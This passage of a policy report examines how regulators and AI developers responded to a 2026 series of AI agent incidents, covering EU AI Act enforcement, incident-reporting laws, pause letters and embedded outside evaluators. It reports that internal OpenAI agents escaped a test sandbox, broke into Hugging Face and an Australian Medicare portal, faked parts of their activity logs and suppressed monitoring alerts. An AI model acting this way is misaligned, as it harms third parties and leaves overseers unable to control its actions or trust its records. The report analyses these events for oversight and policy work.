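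The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and the use of outside evaluators. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. In November Virkkunen described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluations but does not require outsiders to run them. That requirement comes from the code, which also allows exemptions. If the Commission now treats it as part of the law, it will in effect apply to companies that never signed the code, and they may well challenge that in court.

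On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions about the break-ins their agents had carried out that summer. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a report by Euronews. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had disclosed when it released GPT-6 Astra.

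The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a formal case, a breach or a fine under these rules. There is no public sign that it had altered a release.

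Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Virkkunen says requests for information always come first. A formal case would also face a legal difficulty, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it does not cover models that escape from a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act starts to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

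The code might help the Commission here. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed under it to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials may treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law, and breaking it is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that Article 55 requires risk assessment at that stage. The Commission has another reason to be sure of its case, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

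### Floor or record

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard that could shape what the rest of the world expects of developers. On this view, the EU took practices that companies could abandon at any time and made them a minimum standard. The opposing view is that the experts mostly wrote down what the signatories were already doing. Virkkunen came close to endorsing this second view in 2025 when she urged companies to sign a code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

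For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the second view fits better. All three had safety frameworks and published test results before the drafting began. They signed within weeks, which suggests that they did not expect the code to burden them much. It probably did require more of them in two areas, giving access to outside evaluators and sending unredacted reports to a regulator.

Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the code did more than record existing practice. Meta had also published a framework, so if the code had required nothing new, signing would have been an easy way to gain legal certainty. Meta may have objected only to the other chapters, but then it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

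A minimum standard should matter most to companies that had done little. By July 2026 Mistral had still not published the full framework it promised at Seoul, but the code requires it to give one to the AI Office if any of its models has systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the code, but the Act applies to any model they offer in Europe and obliges them to answer a regulator's questions about it, which no voluntary scheme had required of Chinese developers.

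xAI is a less encouraging case. It signed the safety chapter on 31 July 2025 and dropped the cyberattack thresholds from its draft framework in August. The code requires measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, which include cyberattacks. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version, but its published framework became vaguer just as its legal duties began. Nor did the code stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of them signatories or part of one, from weakening their pledges to pause over the following year.

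All of that happened before the Commission could enforce anything, so it shows only that an unenforced minimum standard did not hold companies to their earlier promises. For the leading developers, the code has so far mainly described what they already did, with a few demanding additions. For the others, it sets a legal minimum, and the AI Office has only begun to check whether they meet it.

It may struggle to establish that from paperwork. In November, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results, and where necessary to follow up its questions by running its own tests, fining companies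 and removing models from the market.

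## Incident reporting rules and the incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website and then into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California and the European Union already required developers to report serious failures of their models, and New York and Illinois had passed or were about to pass similar laws. California's rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the other three probably would not have covered it either. The public learned of the break-ins because Hugging Face and the Australian government announced them.

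### What a report is for

An incident report should warn an authority that can act on the danger. California's legislature gave this reason in the law, writing that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

A report can also help others repair the same fault. Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took control of an internal copy of a product made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July so that JFrog could fix it for its other customers. Over several years, reports build a record of what goes wrong and how often. Without that record, legislators depend on whatever companies and journalists choose to publish.

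California's law does more for the first of these aims than for the others. Its reporting section, printed by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It has no provision for telling other developers, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. A published report could show criminals where a system is weak, and companies will probably write more frankly if their rivals cannot read their reports. But the state would not tell another developer whose system has the same fault.

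An AI company might learn of a risk from a competitor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety.

### The duties in four jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | What counts | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
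|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from unauthorised access to model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Nearly the same list | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety agency, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
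| Illinois | Nearly the same list | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours, to appropriate authorities, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Law takes effect 1 January 2027; many of its duties begin in 2028 |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets deadlines by severity | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

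The American laws set a high threshold for reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three kinds of reportable incident in California, two of which require a death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a fourth, deception, which is the only one that can apply when an incident has caused no great harm.

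New York aligned some of its definitions with California's in March 2026, and its final penalties are a tenth of those its legislature first passed. Its 72-hour deadline can begin as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Mondaq, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The Illinois deadline begins in the same way, according to National Law Review. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the time allowed under the EU's code depends on how severe the incident is.

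The report that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 proposes cutting California's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring more kinds of incidents to be reported, according to CalMatters. The legislature has not yet acted on either proposal. The events of the summer suggest that covering more kinds of incidents would matter more than shortening the deadline.

### The attack on Hugging Face

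OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when agents escaped the test environment. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

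Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in publicly, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI agent but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

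An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face again, and concluded that both companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

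California's law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's deception category comes closest to applying, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

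The laws in New York and Illinois were not in force. They would probably have made no difference anyway, because in most cases they apply only to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his 2024 bill that was vetoed, would have covered the attack. He may be right, but he was running for Congress when he said so and had a strong reason to emphasise the consequences of the veto.

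The duty to report under European law is less clear, because the AI Act exempts models not yet on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI never released the research model, but the company was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers. The European Commission could therefore base its case on Sol alone, although OpenAI could reply that Sol played the smaller part and was running in an internal test.

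On the public record, Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first and OpenAI second, and neither was clearly required by law to do so. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing its role within a day of discovering it, but it might not have been able to keep quiet for long. By the time the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the address of an OpenAI server, so it could well have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

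OpenAI also had earlier warnings that it missed or failed to act on, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They make it possible to estimate what a broader reporting rule would have done. Suppose California had required developers to report any serious loss of control over an agent, with or without injury. The deadline would have depended on which event counted as discovery:

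| What OpenAI discovered | Report due within 48 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | 28 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents in a cyber test and let the test continue | 29 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal system | 7 July | 20 July |
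| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face | 22 July | 4 August |

If the events of late May had counted as reportable, a report would have been due a month before the attack, even under the current 15-day deadline. If the discovery of 5 July had been the only reportable event, the report would have been due four days before the attack began under a 48-hour rule, and a week after it ended under a 15-day rule. Once OpenAI knew about Hugging Face, the deadline hardly mattered, because the company went public sooner than either rule would have required.

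An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July, and a company cannot report a problem its managers have not understood. California's emergency office also had no power to stop the test. Still, New York's standard of reasonable belief would have required somebody to ask what the alerts meant together. OpenAI's staff fixed the immediate fault, and the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

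### The Medicare files

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

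OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing what the company described as billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI was conducting such reviews as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so it might not have discovered the breach if Hugging Face had not caught that attack.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

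Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so fear of publicity may have influenced the Australian government's timing too.

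None of the four laws in the first table clearly required a report. California's did not apply because, as before, nobody was killed or hurt. The European duty covers models on the European market, but this was an internal agent in an Australian system. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and the accusation quoted by Cyprus Mail was that OpenAI had delayed, not that it had missed a legal deadline. OpenAI told the victim and the victim told the public, which reverses the order of events at Hugging Face.

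A broader Californian rule would have been of limited help to Australia. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under a 15-day deadline or by 14 August under a 48-hour one, both well before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and the statute does not list foreign governments among those with whom officials may share reports. Australia might have heard through Washington, or not at all. To ensure that the owner of the damaged system was told, a law would have to require the developer to notify victims as well as its own regulator.

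Even so, the Medicare case shows that a reporting law can help in practice by specifying who receives reports. OpenAI reported an intrusion into a national health agency to an inbox for public tips, and the agency treated the report like any other tip. If Australian law had designated an office to receive such reports, the nine days might have been one or two.

Journalists exposed at least one other case. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, and that California's law did not cover this incident either. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. They may have looked for these break-ins because of the attack, or because they expected someone else to find them first.

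### Pauses in training and testing

OpenAI stopped the cyber test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and of models derived from it. It had reacted much less strongly on 5 July, when it knew that its agents had seized control of an internal system but not that they would harm another company. Publicity may partly explain the difference. But the second incident was also far worse, and a company would have reason to stop a model that had attacked an outsider even without press coverage.

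OpenAI then announced broader pauses. In August it said that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* explains. In late September, after another agent in training had got past network restrictions, the company said it would pause the remaining training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so that pause either ended within weeks or came too late in the model's development to delay it much.

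Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test.

No reporting rule required these pauses, and none of the four laws requires a developer to stop training after an incident. The companies did give up time in a close race. Their most likely reasons were the incidents themselves, the prospect of lawsuits and the attention of customers and politicians. These reasons are hard to separate because the public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face by the time OpenAI learned what its agents had done. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost a month before telling anyone in Australia, and there is no sign that the breach alone led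 to a separate pause. This is only weak evidence that private knowledge motivates a company less than public embarrassment, because OpenAI had already tightened its security by then.

After the Hugging Face attack, the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI and its lawyers check what had happened. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behaviour and published their findings, including an estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI did not have to give METR and Redwood access, and without their work the public would have only the company's account.

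OpenAI also decided what the two groups could look at. Mission Local reports that their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised their report but said that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Encode AI campaigns for mandatory audits, but the dates support his criticism, because the review period begins a month after an internal team first saw agents reaching the internet. A regulator reading a mandatory report would probably want to start with that month.

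### The inquiries and the California lawsuit

State attorneys general acted before most other American officials. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says it never did, which matters because several of the legal duties depend on release. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

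California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month, and sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the material the company handed over included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says OpenAI did admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

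No court has tested these claims, and "lost control" could cover anything from a stray web request to the attack on Hugging Face. But if the figure is roughly right, an investigation of about two months uncovered dozens of incidents that California's reporting law had not required anyone to report. Bonta obtained the figure through his general investigative power as attorney general, so he did not need an AI law. He used that power because the attack was already public.

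In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls on its testing and discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. The state asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. The company points to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to the organisations affected.

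Much of the case rests on material that OpenAI published itself. Bonta cites, for example, OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, which is the strongest objection to relying on voluntary disclosure combined with lawsuits. But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI in the complaint for withholding information, so staying silent is also risky, at least for a company already under investigation. Mandatory reporting would reduce the problem, because if all developers had to report the same facts, a developer would gain little by being less candid than its rivals.

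In an order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked his agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The earlier law, SB 53, had some influence here because its failure to cover the attack showed what to amend. It already had a definition, a deadline and an office to receive reports, and officials admitted that the attack fell outside the definition. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, also called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The gap would probably have gone unnoticed for longer without the publicity, and Newsom would have had to design a reporting system from scratch if SB 53 had not existed.

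Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. Its investigation also covers why the government's systems did not detect the intrusion. Information Age says the breach has given the Labor government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation in 2027, which suggests that ministers were already considering a law. The breach may bring the law forward or make it stricter, but there is no text yet to judge by.

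The federal response added no duty to report incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the White House Accord's wording on models that hack other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the Accord does not require signatories to tell any government about such an incident, even if an agent breaks into a foreign ministry.

### Reports filed with California

California's Office of Emergency Services has not published how many incident reports it has received since the state's law took effect in January 2026, so the number is not known outside the state government and the companies. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no annual report filed so far. The first report, due on 1 January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety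 or national security.

Compliance is equally uncertain. At the August hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee responsible for the law, said that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the state had no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction fits 2026 well, although the incidents that became public did not break the reporting rule.

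Developers' confidential summaries on internal models could fill some of the gap. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was internal, so a summary might have mentioned it. But if the company had not recognised the danger, the summary would not have described it.

A total of zero in the January report could therefore mean that no model had killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, or that a developer had failed to report such an incident. It would not show that developers had kept control of their agents, since more than 80 failures at one company could all have fallen below the threshold.

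## Public calls to pause or slow AI development

In 2023, tens of thousands of people asked AI developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. A developer that did so could lose its lead over competitors, whereas reporting an incident takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. In 2026, many of the developers' own staff and some of their chief executives said that the industry might need to slow down.

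### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk.

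*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Future of Life Institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also asked governments for milder measures, including liability rules for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and new regulators.

No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and Musk launched a new competitor, xAI, in July. OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories wanted. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within six months, though nobody outside OpenAI could verify what it was training. The letter was probably not his reason, since he also told the senators that it took the wrong approach and that audits, testing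 and safety standards mattered more.

No government imposed a moratorium either. By the end of the six months, fifteen companies had made the White House pledges, which included testing models before release but not training them more slowly.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

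The employees of frontier US AI companies who signed the letter on pacing asked for much less than the signatories of 2023. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if necessary. A company could endorse the letter without delaying or shrinking its own training runs.

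Asking for so little is defensible. A developer cannot see what its rivals are training, so nobody could check a slowdown without new tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that it will be too late to coordinate unless someone has already laid the groundwork.

OpenAI supported the effort in a statement saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The 2023 signatories had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new models, and had replied that the point had come. Three years later, OpenAI still placed it in the future. Altman himself sounded more concerned. He said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's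 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). The first step needed no new law, unlike the government power to block releases that Amodei had called for in June.

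President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators is the only one of the three steps that companies have clearly begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing some of the evidence about a model's risks would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

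Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms with such ties.

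Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One source said Anthropic changed its position on 8 October, before the dispute became public, so bad press probably does not explain the concession.

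OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
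| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which employees the team can interview | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and selected tests and records |
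| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators, which come close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

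OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge to match this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is strong evidence because Transluce depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the broader assessment they plan for early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes "scoped rules of access". METR, which works almost as an insider at Anthropic, will examine misbehaviour in one large training run at OpenAI. Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, likens Goodfire's role to contract work and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

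OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could satisfy it without giving anyone the same access as an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders study unreleased models and records that it could have kept private, and Apollo and Transluce can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

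Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over their communications with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals may make their colleagues more careful about what they tell evaluators.

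The reported terms let evaluators inspect and publish, but not stop a training run or delay a release. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a launch. This is probably the most direct way for an evaluator's finding to change a decision, though it still depends on people inside the organisation.

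### Slowing alone and slowing together

No coordinated slowdown is publicly known. OpenAI and Anthropic separately paused some work after their agents' break-ins. The day after announcing its evaluators, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model is rated High for speeding up AI development, which is the kind of progress the July signatories wanted to be able to pace.

Critics can therefore argue that the companies' support has required very little of them. Signing a letter about future tools did not oblige anyone to act, and CNA notes that the companies have presented evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. The critics in the CNBC report say that letting the companies write the rules is like relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

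The companies reply that none of them can slow down alone, because a rival would take its customers and build the dangerous models anyway. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies might all prefer a joint slowdown to a race but can't trust each other to stick to one. Holden Karnofsky used a similar argument to defend Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

This reply is a stronger argument against long pauses than against short ones. OpenAI still sought funding at a very high valuation soon after its pauses and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could evidently survive a delay of a few weeks. A developer might not survive a six-month pause, and no leading developer has tried one.

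A binding agreement would solve the dilemma, but it would expose companies to more lawsuits under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Safety is an unreliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

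However, antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own or from asking Congress for a limit that binds everyone. Antitrust is a good reason to involve the government, as the July signatories tried to do, but it does not justify doing nothing more. Companies that wanted a joint slowdown could ask Congress for an exemption, or ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

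### The dialogue with China

Governments would also have to deal with developers abroad. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

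Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports the most specific result, which was Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The reported agreement extends a narrower understanding President Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

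On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which annoyed China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the talks have brought the two countries no closer to the cooperation on the pace of AI development that Amodei proposed.

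### Whether the letters helped milder measures

Defenders of the pause letter can argue that its main effect was indirect, because audits and reporting rules look moderate once prominent people have demanded a moratorium. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, when an extreme demand discredits everyone who wants something similar.

The best evidence for an indirect effect comes from 2023. In April twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with one of their own. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The twelve found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for it. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman rejected the letter's proposal in favour of audits and safety standards. That September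 METR said responsible scaling policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

Unlike timing alone, these examples show that the letter reached people who were writing rules, but they do not show that the rules would have been weaker without it. EU governments had proposed provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, before the letter, and ChatGPT had made the subject hard for legislators to ignore. METR was developing its own ideas with Anthropic and others.

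The evidence that public calls influenced decisions in 2026 is mostly timing. Six days after Amodei's essay, Governor Newsom asked how to require outside evaluators, but the idea was already in SB 1047. The White House Accord followed 17 days after the essay and included a weaker version of Amodei's first step. Amodei may well have helped put evaluators on the agenda, but the escaped agents had given Trump and the companies a reason to want outside checks regardless of his essay.

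The calls to slow down may have made auditors more acceptable, but the Accord also fits a less flattering account, in which auditors gave Trump and the companies something to offer instead of a slowdown. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and left the pace of development to them.

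## How companies and political institutions differ

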